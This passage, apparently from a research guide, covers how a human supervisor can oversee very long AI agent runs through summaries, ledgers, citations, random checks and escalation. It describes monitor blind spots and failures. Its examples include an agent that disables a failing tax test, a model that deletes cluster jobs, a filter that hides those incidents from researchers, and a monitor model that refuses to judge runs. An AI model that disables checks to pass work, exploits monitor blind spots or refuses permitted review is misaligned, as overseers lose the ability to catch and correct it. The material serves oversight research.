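| Fixed record of facts | Segment: 412. Step: 31. Action: disabled a test. Test: sales-tax rounding. Last result: failed. Restored in this segment: no. |
| Summary with citations | The agent disabled a failing test of sales-tax rounding (segment 412, step 31). Two evaluators rate the severity 8 out of 10, with high confidence. The third rates it 3, because the agent's to-do list includes restoring the test (segment 412, step 35). |

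Scores are the easiest form to handle in bulk, because a program can sort 800 of them and pass on the highest. But the supervisor cannot tell from a score of 6.3 what went wrong, and scores can hide patterns. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks. Each click looks harmless, so a monitor that reduces each interaction to a number may miss the fraud. Similarly, if the billing agent disabled one minor test in each of twelve segments, the supervisor might see only twelve low scores and miss the pattern.

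Free text lets an evaluator describe a fault nobody anticipated or explain how one event led to another. But it tends to lose exact details, and its tone can mislead. The free-text version in the table is accurate, but few supervisors would realise from it that the test had failed and was now switched off. Evaluators may also use different names for the same test, which makes their reports harder to match.

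If evaluators fill in a record with fixed fields, a program can match related entries. For example, it could list every test the agent disabled and cross off those it later restored, which would connect segments 412 and 430 without relying on a model to find the link. But evaluators can't record a fault if the designer didn't provide a field for it. And if the record contains only facts, someone else has to decide how much they matter.

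Citations let the supervisor check a claim, but only if every round of summarising preserves them. A biology paper, *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (2026), describes a system that groups weekly observations of cells into three or four phases. Each phase cites the identifiers of the observations behind it, so a reader can trace a statement about a phase back to particular weeks. However, a cited passage may not support the claim, and citations do not help with findings that the summary leaves out.

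### How much detail condensing loses

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a trade-off between how abstract a stored summary is and how well an agent can later recall details. A supervisor reading evaluators' summaries faces much the same problem as an agent that must condense its own history and later answer questions from it.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost when an agent's transcript is condensed. In one experiment, a model answered 46% of questions correctly when it was given the exact steps of a simulated run that contained the answer. When it was given condensed versions of the same steps, it answered between 27% and 37% correctly, depending on which of four memory systems had condensed them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these systems suit ordinary conversation, which contains a lot of repetition, whereas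 almost every line of an agent's transcript may record a change that matters later.

A model that read full transcripts of real tasks often did better than one that relied on condensed memory. The best existing memory system scored 46%, compared with 52% for the same model reading whole transcripts. A system built for the study scored 57%. It records what changed at each step and what caused the change, and it can search by keyword. These results suggest that a well-chosen record can be more useful than the full text, at least for a fairly weak model (here, Qwen3-32B).

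No single form seems to be best for every question. In *MESA*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) stored agents' histories in five forms, including text summaries, a timeline and the raw steps, and tested all 31 combinations. For most types of question, the best combination included several forms but not all five, and it varied from task to task. A system that learned which forms to consult for each question beat the strongest rival by 8.5% and read 41% less evidence than it would have with all five. A supervisor may need only free text to check whether the billing migration is on schedule, but needs the record and the original passage to find out what happened to the tax test.

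A summary can also combine paraphrase with exact text. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) condense an agent's failed runs so that another model can work out why they failed. A model summarises ten steps at a time and sees the summary of the previous ten, which helps it trace causes from one batch to the next. It copies the agent's actions word for word, because a small change in a command can alter its effect. When an output is too intricate to summarise, such as a long error trace, the model leaves a placeholder and a program inserts the original text, up to three times per run. The diagnosis then links each confirmed fact to evidence in the transcript. For each weakness, it also lists competing explanations and the evidence that would rule them out. This could be a useful way to report disagreement among evaluators.

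### Anthropic's hierarchical summaries

Sumers and colleagues built their monitoring system for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. Anthropic could predict some kinds of abuse, such as spam, but expected to learn about others only after launch. It kept its existing classifiers, which check individual interactions for known harms, and added summaries to find unanticipated abuse.

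First, a model condenses each interaction, which may include images, to a few hundred tokens. The summary has a set structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret to make the summariser harder to attack.

Hundreds of these summaries fit in one context window. In the second step, a model reads them together and writes a usage report, with citations, that breaks down what the user was doing and analyses possible harms. This step can expose a click farm because hundreds of similar clicks appear side by side.

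The model also assigns a harm tier, using Anthropic's definitions and examples, so that reviewers know which reports to read. Its instructions are to flag plainly harmful behaviour even when no definition covers it. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although Anthropic's list of harms did not explicitly include them.

If a human reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The citations let the reviewer find the evidence quickly, and the random sample helps show whether the model chose unusual examples. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

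A company could use the same procedure on the billing run, with segments in place of interactions. Grouping the segment reports by software component would put everything about the tax module in one batch, even if the segments were hundreds apart. The random sample would be less useful, because it is better for checking general patterns than for finding rare events. If three of the 800 segments contained faults, a reviewer who read 20 segments at random would have only about a 7% chance of seeing any of them.

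### How good the summaries were

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals, using both real traffic and internal tests. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Anthropic counted "Yes" and "Mostly" as good enough, and 96% of the summaries met that standard for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

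These scores are high, but a long run could still produce many mistakes. If the billing evaluators did equally well, about 32 of their 800 reports would be too inaccurate and 16 would leave out too much. The raters also tested only one summarising model, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person who compares one summary with one interaction may not know which details will matter once hundreds of summaries are combined. For example, a rater could reasonably call the summary of a single false click complete even if it left out one of those details.

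Sumers and colleagues did not rate the usage reports in the same way, because these contain broader inferences that are harder to check. They say the reports were highly reliable in practice. They also compared the model's harm ratings with reviewers' decisions, measuring precision (the share of flagged users who broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breakers the system flagged). But reviewers read the original interactions only when a usage report looked worrying. If a report made a harmful user look innocent, they would probably miss the mistake, so the recall figure may be too high.

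Human ratings are also slow to collect, and Sumers and colleagues said they were working on automated measures. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) offers one. Its method splits a text into passages of up to 200 words, builds a hierarchy of summaries above them and draws questions from each level. The questions test how much of the broad account and the fine detail a summary preserves. The experiments used 300 English texts of about 5,000 tokens each, so they do not establish how well the method works on agent transcripts. For the billing run, a developer could give a model only the summary, ask it which tests were still switched off at the end, and check its answer against the software.

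### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes a review of the first week in which employees used Claude Opus 4 for coding. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 runs. A researcher then read the transcripts themselves for the 50 or so most suspicious runs, in a viewer that included notes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

By April 2026, this process included hierarchical summaries. Anthropic explains in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview that monitors first flag suspicious exchanges. For one of the two monitors, a second stage discards 95% of the flags and summarises the rest, so about 30 transcript summaries reach a researcher each week. Across the whole system, researchers read about 50 runs a week.

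Anthropic tested the second stage by hiding five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. In real use, the monitors flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs, but the second stage didn't pass either on to the researchers. Testing only the monitors would not have revealed this weakness. Anthropic thinks the likely cause was the second stage's focus on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, and says it would have liked to see both incidents. It also adjusts the filters regularly without measuring how many real problems each change hides.

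Summaries also can't cover runs that the system never examined. According to the blog post on the August 2026 report, the monitor that sees both instructions and responses covered 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents. The same post acknowledges that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

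A developer who knows exactly what trace a fault leaves can search the raw transcripts for it instead of relying on summaries, which might omit it. When Anthropic looked for test runs in which models had reached the internet, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, or about 2%. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

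### Ledgers that separate facts from judgment

In Anthropic's system, the model that writes a usage report also judges how harmful the behaviour was. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) splits the writing and the judging between two agents. The first reads the transcript and fills in a ledger, a short record of relevant facts in fixed fields. The second sees only the ledger and rates how suspicious the run is on a scale from 1 to 5.

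They tested this on runs in which an agent reads a user's email to work out what the user owes friends, then pays them. They rearranged steps and added irrelevant searches to produce runs in six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They placed a violation at the beginning, middle or end of a run, and paired each faulty run with a harmless one that was otherwise identical.

The monitor took four kinds of test: finding one relevant fact in a long text (retrieval), working out whom a description referred to (tracking), combining entries from different places (adding up), and comparing an action with a restriction set by the user (rule checking). Seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations took these tests. Each also served as an ordinary monitor that read the whole transcript and gave a score from 1 to 5.

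Yang and colleagues measured success by the suspicion gap:

Δ = μ(malicious) − μ(benign)

Here μ is the average suspicion score for each group of runs. The largest possible gap is 4, and a gap of zero means the monitor gives both groups the same average score. A monitor that gives every run a 4 catches all the violations, but its gap is zero, the same as that of a monitor that gives every run a 1. If the gap is negative, the monitor gives harmless runs higher suspicion scores on average than faulty ones.

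The gap between the average scores of faulty and harmless runs does not show how much the two groups overlap. Suppose every harmless run scores 2. If every faulty run scores 3, the gap is 1 and a threshold of 2.5 separates the groups perfectly. If half the faulty runs score 5 and the other half score 1, the gap is still 1, but the same threshold misses half of the faulty runs.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read whole transcripts, the gap between its suspicion of harmful and harmless versions shrank as runs grew longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. In runs of more than 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors could even be more suspicious of the harmless versions. The decline was sharpest in retrieval and adding up. In tracking and rule checking, the monitor did poorly at every length, so length was not the only problem.

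With ledgers, the gap for the same model stayed above 1.5 in most of the tests, even in the longest runs. Rule checking improved for all seven models. The weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex tests, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before a ledger helps it.

Ledgers also helped avoid refusals in the adding-up test. As an ordinary monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any of the runs under 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the review for a request to help with wrongdoing. It did not refuse when asked in neutral terms to extract entries from a log. However, the neutral wording sometimes hid what the entries meant, so the second agent gave faulty runs lower scores than they deserved. The same could happen in the billing run if a ledger contained the entry "test settings changed: 1". The entry would be accurate, but it would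 omit that the agent changed the setting just after the test failed, which the supervisor would need to know.

Facts and judgment were less separate than the design suggests. In three of the four tests, the first agent wrote PASS or FAIL in the ledger. The second agent's instructions told it to trust the ledger and linked a PASS to a score of 1 and a clear FAIL to a score of 4 or more, so the first agent had already made the main decision. Only the ledger in the adding-up test listed facts without a verdict, and that was the test in which the second agent sometimes missed what the facts meant.

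It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using two agents. The first agent's instructions were written for the kind of violation in each test and stated that the transcript was synthetic. The ordinary monitor had only general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour. Xu's privacy monitors improved greatly when they had a specific question to answer, and the same may have happened here. A fairer comparison would give the specific question to a single monitor that reads the whole transcript.

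A single evaluator can partly separate facts from judgment by writing the facts first. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report includes a template for reviewing a model's reasoning, in which the reviewing model first lists observations and relevant quotations without judging them. It then analyses them against set criteria and gives each problem a severity score from 0 to 10. A supervisor who disagrees with the score can still use the observations.

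Ledgers reduce what the second agent reads, but the first agent still has to read everything. Yang and colleagues also used a different ledger for each kind of violation, so checking the billing run for four kinds would take four passes, or about $640 at the earlier price of $160 each. No single agent could fill in a ledger for the whole run, which is more than 15 million tokens long.

The company could instead have each evaluator fill in a ledger for its 20,000-token segment. Ordinary monitors still worked reasonably well on some tests at that length, so the main benefit would come from merging the ledgers. If the agent disabled one minor test in each of twelve segments, all twelve free-text reports might omit the change. A program that merged the ledgers would list all twelve tests and show which ones the agent never restored, provided each evaluator had recorded the change. Each ledger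 should also have a free-text field for anything the other fields do not cover.

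## How the supervisor reads, checks and decides

After a program merges the ledgers from the billing run, the supervisor has a few pages of findings, each linked to the passage it is based on. The supervisor still has to decide which findings to believe and whether the evaluators missed anything.

### A procedure for the supervisor

No published source seems to set out the supervisor's whole job step by step. The procedure below combines practices from several systems:

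1. Read the top summary alongside the task agent's original assignment.
2. Rank the concerns by how likely each one is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could undo that harm.
3. Starting at the top of the list, drill down to the transcript passage behind each concern and read what happened before and after it.
4. Pick some segments at random from those that nobody flagged, and read them in full.
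5. Ask evaluators specific questions about anything that is still unclear. If a new concern has come up by now, return to step 2.
6. Accept the work, send it back with corrections, escalate it or stop the agent.

In the billing run, the supervisor ranks a possible leak of customer data above a misspelled heading, even if only the misspelling is certain. To check the disabled tax test, the supervisor follows the links to segments 412 and 430 and sees that the agent turned the test back on. The test may still fail, so the supervisor asks an evaluator to run it. If it does fail, the supervisor sends the tax module back to the agent.

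Step 4 is the easiest to skip, because nothing in the summary prompts the supervisor to do it. Suppose the evaluators flag 40 of the 800 segments and the supervisor confirms faults in 10 of them. The supervisor knows that three quarters of the flags were false alarms, but has learned nothing about the other 760 segments. The summary would look the same whether those segments contained no faults or a hundred. If the supervisor reads 20 of them and finds faults in two, the best estimate is that about 76 of the 760 are faulty, far more than the 10 the evaluators found.

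A fault found this way also shows what the evaluators overlook, so the company can have them search every segment for that kind of fault. The rarer the faults the company wants to find, the more segments it needs to check.

### How much checking is worthwhile

A supervisor who trusts the evaluators too much will check too little. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, estimates what this costs, using a model of a person who checks AI-written drafts. Each draft has at most one fault that matters, and q is the share of drafts that have one. If there is a fault, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A fault costs R minutes to repair if the checker finds it and c minutes if it slips through. The checking time that minimises the total expected cost is

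V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

If the share of drafts with a fault, q, is below the threshold q†, checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. With those values, if 10% of drafts have a fault, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft.

Underestimating how often drafts are faulty does much more harm than overestimating it. A checker who believes that only 1% of drafts are faulty will spend less than a minute on each. That saves about 12 minutes of checking, but the checker ends up 33 minutes worse off overall because more faults slip through. A checker who wrongly believes that every draft is faulty spends 24 minutes on each and ends up only 7 minutes worse off.

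At the best checking time, the share of drafts with missed faults is q†, which does not depend on q. A more reliable drafter therefore saves the checker time but doesn't make the final work more accurate, until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making faults easier to find both saves time and improves accuracy. If links to the source cut κ from 5 minutes to 2, the best checking time falls to about 7 minutes and the share of drafts with missed faults falls to 0.34%.

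Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was led to believe that errors were ten times rarer than in reality, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true error rate, it let none through. The experiment used one model and no people, but it shows why a supervisor needs a realistic estimate of how often the evaluators are wrong. Random checks are one way to get that estimate.

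### Transect and a run of 13 million tokens

Transect, a tool built by Pilditch and colleagues, does much of the reading in this procedure. The user first describes the task and defines the activities to look for. Transect then puts the run on a timeline, with one turn for each output of the main agent, and applies two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use or messages from a human operator, without calling a model. Judged scanners ask one or more models to label what the agent was doing. The report shows both kinds of result on the same timeline and links every label to the turns it came from. In some settings, a further model can review labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a random selection of others, which applies the idea behind step 4 to the judges' own work.

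Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. It was asked to find a way to detect changes in data that make a model less accurate, while ignoring harmless ones. The main agent deployed sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the run's tokens, which someone reading only the main agent's output would have missed.

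According to the report, the agent spent a long opening stretch dealing with permissions and tools, often with the operator's help. Writing and self-review then used about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work, while thinking up solutions used only about 22,000. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the judge labelled two as "Hypothesising" and 56 as "Reflecting".

The timeline also showed that the reviewers found no match for 18 of the agent's 46 references in three registries of published work. The human-written paper behind the brief had four such references out of 69. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented a reference, so someone would have to look up all 18.

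The shortage of hypotheses has at least two possible explanations. The agent may have come up with few ideas, or it may have developed them while doing other work. A judge that gives each output a single main label could easily miss ideas developed that way. The label counts alone can't show which explanation is right, but a reviewer can follow the links to the relevant turns.

Agreement among the judges does not show that their labels are right either. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%), but Pilditch and colleagues warn that this measures only consistency. Testing whether the labels are right would require something independent, such as labels from human experts. The judge was also the same model as the task agent, and Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Transect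 can use several different judge models instead, although they may share errors too.

### Stepping in before an irreversible action

A supervisor following a run live has to decide whether to intervene without knowing how the run will end. *ReplayRCA* tested this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and the action the agent was about to take. It could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run.

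To measure the effect of an intervention, the experimenters restored the simulation to the moment before the agent's action, replaced that action with the supervisor's alternative and let the same agent continue. They did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action. The effect is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points. The supervisor also lost 5 points for each interruption.

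| Supervisor | Average effect on failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net damage prevented, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

The top two are too close to separate, and only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors were statistically significant.

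All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed mainly in what they did and when. The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Sol, whose corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it read complete runs and knew they had failed. That was among the best results of the 13 models tested in that role. As a live supervisor on the same runs, it raised the rate by only 30.6 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. A company that chose its live supervisor by how well it explains past failures could easily choose the wrong one.

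False alarms did little damage here because the agent usually finished the task anyway, but in the billing run, a false alarm that stopped the agent overnight could waste many hours. The five supervisors ranked in the same order at every interruption penalty from 0 to 20 points, but a company would have to set that penalty for its own work.

None of these supervisors worked from summaries. The failing runs averaged about 14,000 tokens, less than one segment of the billing run, so a supervisor could read everything. The agents were also small models making unintentional mistakes. The results therefore don't indicate how well a supervisor would do with a few pages of summaries of a run a thousand times longer.

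### Finding the right passage

A supervisor who looks beyond the summaries has to work out which parts of a long record matter. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of people using computers, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced runs that looked competent but did the wrong thing. In one, the person drew a pentagon when the instruction was to draw a triangle, then coloured and exported the design correctly.

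The judges saw the original record, not a summary. Some received the screenshots and actions all at once, up to a limit of 300. Others could use tools to choose which parts to inspect, which is closer to drilling down. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest cases, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Record supplied all at once | Judge chose what to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
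| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |

Being able to choose helped GPT-5.5, made no real difference to Gemini and made Qwen worse. The two set-ups also differed in how they handled screenshots and context, so the tools may not explain the whole change. All three models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may choose better.

The best judge rejected 90% of the bad runs but also 28% of the good ones. If one run in ten were bad, about three quarters of the runs it rejected would be good. A developer who used these verdicts to train an agent would discard many good runs.

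The judges also needed the instruction to know what to look for. Without it, Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched the request, so the supervisor should keep the original assignment at hand. Judges identified unwanted side effects, such as posting an unrequested update to a channel for all staff, less often than any other type of failure. A supervisor could therefore ask the evaluators to list everything the agent did that the assignment did not call for.

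### Escalating through tiers

Several levels of reviewers can settle most cases before they reach a person. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built such a system for medical questions, with AI agents in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent gives a risk rating, its confidence and its reasoning, and says whether to escalate. A case can move up if any agent in the tier requests it or if the tier as a whole agrees. The tier above can refuse the case and send it back with feedback. A final agent then decides, using the question, all the individual opinions, each tier's conclusion and summaries of the discussions.

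The power to refuse matters because a single objection starts an escalation. In the earlier example with five evaluators per segment, that rule wrongly flagged about 180 sound segments of the billing run. A second tier could reject most of these before they reached the supervisor.

Kim and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of triage decisions, and it scored 62.0%, against 57.1% for the best alternatives. In another test, removing the first tier hurt performance most. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense because later tiers can only correct what reaches them, so if the first tier escalates 70% of faults, even perfect reviewers above it cannot catch more than 70%.

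These were short questions, however. In the billing run, the first tier reads all 16 million tokens while the later tiers read only a small part, so a strong first tier would account for most of the cost. The company might have to accept weaker evaluators there and use random checks to find what they miss.

In the medical system, agents often requested human review even when they were more than 90% confident, mostly because they had rated the risk as high or critical. Escalating cases for high risk as well as uncertainty would also suit the billing run. If an evaluator is certain that the agent is about to delete customer records, a person should still make the decision. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

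### Setting the threshold

The company also has to decide how much concern should be enough to block or change an action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a threshold that adjusts itself. At each decision, the task agent proposes several options and gives each a value U. One option is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several overseers score every option, and Δ is the total difference between an option's scores and the scores for the fallback. The system chooses the option with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ sets the level of caution. After each decision, it updates λ by the rule

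new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is 1 if the decision caused harm and 0 if it did not, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless decisions therefore cancel out one harmful one, so λ tends to settle where about one decision in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, whatever order the cases come in, as long as enough caution always leads to a harmless fallback.

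They tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and about half of the most thorough patches contained a security flaw that they had told the agent to plant. Ten copies of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. These copies did not read summaries of the agent's work. The system accepted a flawed patch for 5.0% of the problems when the target was 5%, and for 9.7% when the target was 10%.

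The overseers kept the rate of harm down, but often by giving up the better patch. At the 5% target, the chosen patches solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% when the system always took the most thorough patch and 12.0% when it always took the least thorough one, which was the safe fallback.

The rule also requires information about whether each decision caused harm. The experimenters knew which patches contained planted flaws, but a company would often find out late or not at all. Random checks could supply some of this information. If the billing supervisor found a serious fault in a segment that nobody had flagged, the system would become more cautious, and if the checks found none, it would slowly become less cautious. The method still works when feedback is late or contains random errors, provided the delay has a limit and the errors average out. Overman and Bayati caution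 that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it adjusts in response to harm that has already happened.

### Human supervisors and fluent reports

The way a report is written can affect how much a human supervisor checks. No published experiment seems to have given some reviewers summaries and others full transcripts of the same long runs, then compared how many faults each group found. The user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closest, but each had only 12 participants and fairly short tasks.

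In one study, participants used three kinds of summary to decide whether an agent's answer was right. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this interface, participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85 standard deviations).

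People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A clear account of sensible steps can be persuasive even when one step went wrong, so the supervisor should check important claims against the source even when they sound right.

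Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, tested a tool that shows a long research run as a tree of the agent's decisions, including the directions it abandoned. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with the tree and another in an ordinary chat workspace, with the full transcript available in both. The participants reported that the tree helped them understand the agent's decisions and made the work less demanding. But these are self-reports, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suh and colleagues also point out that asking the agent for a summary is only a partial solution, because a person who was away during the run may not know which decisions to ask about.

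A supervisor's expertise can matter more than the format of the report. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh's study for the research organisation Data & Society, describes a computational biology lab they observed testing AI agents on its own kind of work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range, and the agent would have passed if judged on its output alone. The scientists found the error when they reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

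A summary that said the agent had calculated the average speeds and met the accuracy target would have given them little reason to look. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

Knowing the subject can also make checking much faster. The lab's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they did not, there was an error earlier in the analysis. But the plot could still look plausible when every label was off by one frame, which could happen when an agent moved data between two programming languages that number frames differently. For the billing software, someone who knows the tax rules could pick a few invoices that are easy to get wrong and compare the totals, but would also need to ask about faults that leave the totals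 unchanged.

Few supervisors have time to trace every result in this way. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Most of the researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed said they typically spent an hour or more making sense of a run, even with the tools they had built for themselves. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it.

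Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent and failures become harder to notice. The billing company could counter this by occasionally planting a known fault in the material and checking whether the supervisor finds it.

The supervisor also needs the power to act. Passi and Singh warn that people can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing. They recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or order it to redo the work, and give those people enough time and training. At the billing company, a supervisor who finds a serious tax error the day before launch must be able to delay the launch.

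## How the cost of oversight grows with task length

The billing supervisor can probably handle a run of 16 million tokens. If the next run is 40 times as long, the company needs to know which parts of the work will grow 40-fold and which will hardly change.

The case for layers of summaries rests on the hope that the supervisor's workload will hardly grow as tasks get longer. No published source seems to set out this argument in full. Foster treats the supervisor's attention as scarce but doesn't say how fast the demand for it grows. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest mathematical result, a proof that a judge can decide a debate by reading a tiny part of it, and that this part grows very slowly. The proof does not cover summaries, so the derivation below is a reconstruction.

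### Why the supervisor's reading stays short

Suppose a transcript has T tokens and is divided into T/s segments of s tokens each. An evaluator writes a report of m tokens on each segment. A summarising model then condenses each group of b reports into one summary, also of m tokens. Other models condense these summaries in the same way until b or fewer remain, and those go to the supervisor.

The supervisor therefore starts with at most b × m tokens, however large T is. Each round divides the number of summaries by b. If the evaluators' reports count as the first layer, the number of layers is log_b(T/s), rounded up, where log_b(x) is the exponent to which b must be raised to get x.

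For the billing run, let m be 500 tokens, which leaves more room for citations than the 200 assumed earlier, and let b be 40. The 800 reports total 400,000 tokens. Summarising them in groups of 40 gives 20 summaries totalling 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words. A person would take 23 to 45 minutes to read them at the pace used earlier.

A run 40 times longer has 32,000 segments, and the reports on them are as long as the whole billing transcript. But one more round of summarising is enough to bring the supervisor's reading back to 10,000 tokens:

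| | Billing run | Run 40 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 16 million tokens | 640 million tokens |
| Segments | 800 | 32,000 |
| Layers of summaries | 2 | 3 |
| Supervisor's first reading | 10,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| One drill-down, layer by layer | 40,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens |
| One pass by evaluators, at $10 per million tokens | $160 | $6,400 |

In the drill-down, the supervisor picks a suspicious group summary, reads the 40 reports beneath it and then reads one segment. Each extra layer adds 20,000 tokens, so the amount of reading grows with the logarithm of the run's length. If every layer preserves its citations, the supervisor can skip the layers in between and go straight to the segment. Reading those layers is still useful for finding where a summary went wrong.

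Total oversight cost grows in proportion to the length of the run, because evaluators have to read all of it. With five evaluators per segment, reading the transcript costs $800 for the billing run and $32,000 for the longer one. Condensing the reports costs little by comparison. With one evaluator and one report per segment, reading the billing run costs $160, and the summarising models read 400,000 tokens of reports, which adds $4.

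If the supervisor's first reading stays the same length as the task grows, each segment also gets less space in it. The billing supervisor's 10,000 tokens allow 12.5 tokens per segment, or about nine words. In the longer run, each segment gets less than a third of a token. The arrangement can work at that length only if almost everything in the run is routine and the summarising models can identify the exceptions.

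### What monitoring costs in practice

There seem to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how the cost of monitoring rises with the length of a run. The closest figures are for the cost of testing agents. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, costs between $715 and $935. On a similar set of 517 problems that include images, the most expensive model cost $2,270.

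Shi and colleagues wanted to save money by stopping runs whose outcome was already clear. They reasoned that asking a language model to judge every step would cancel out the savings, so they trained small classifiers on signs such as repeated actions and error messages. The classifiers take well under a millisecond per step on one processor core. On SWE-bench Verified, they stopped about 35% of runs early, which removed 26% of all steps, and predicted the outcome correctly for 95% of the stopped runs.

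A classifier like this predicts whether the agent will pass the benchmark's tests, not what it did wrong along the way. It also needs past runs with known outcomes. But the billing company could use a classifier that takes little compute to choose which segments need five evaluators and which need only one, provided it checked some of the latter at random.

The cost of oversight also depends on how often evaluators reread old material. Suppose an evaluator reads the entire billing run so far after each segment, and its context window is large enough to hold it. It reads 20,000 tokens the first time, 40,000 the second and 16 million the last. The total is 6.4 billion tokens, or about $64,000 before any discount for repeated text. A run 40 times longer would cost about 1,600 times as much to oversee. The cost grows in proportion to length only if evaluators read each passage a fixed number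 of times and rely on short notes for earlier material.

### More segments bring more alarms

The limit of b × m tokens applies to the supervisor's first reading, but not to the checking and decisions that follow. If evaluators wrongly flag 1% of sound segments, the billing run produces about 8 false alarms and the longer run about 320.

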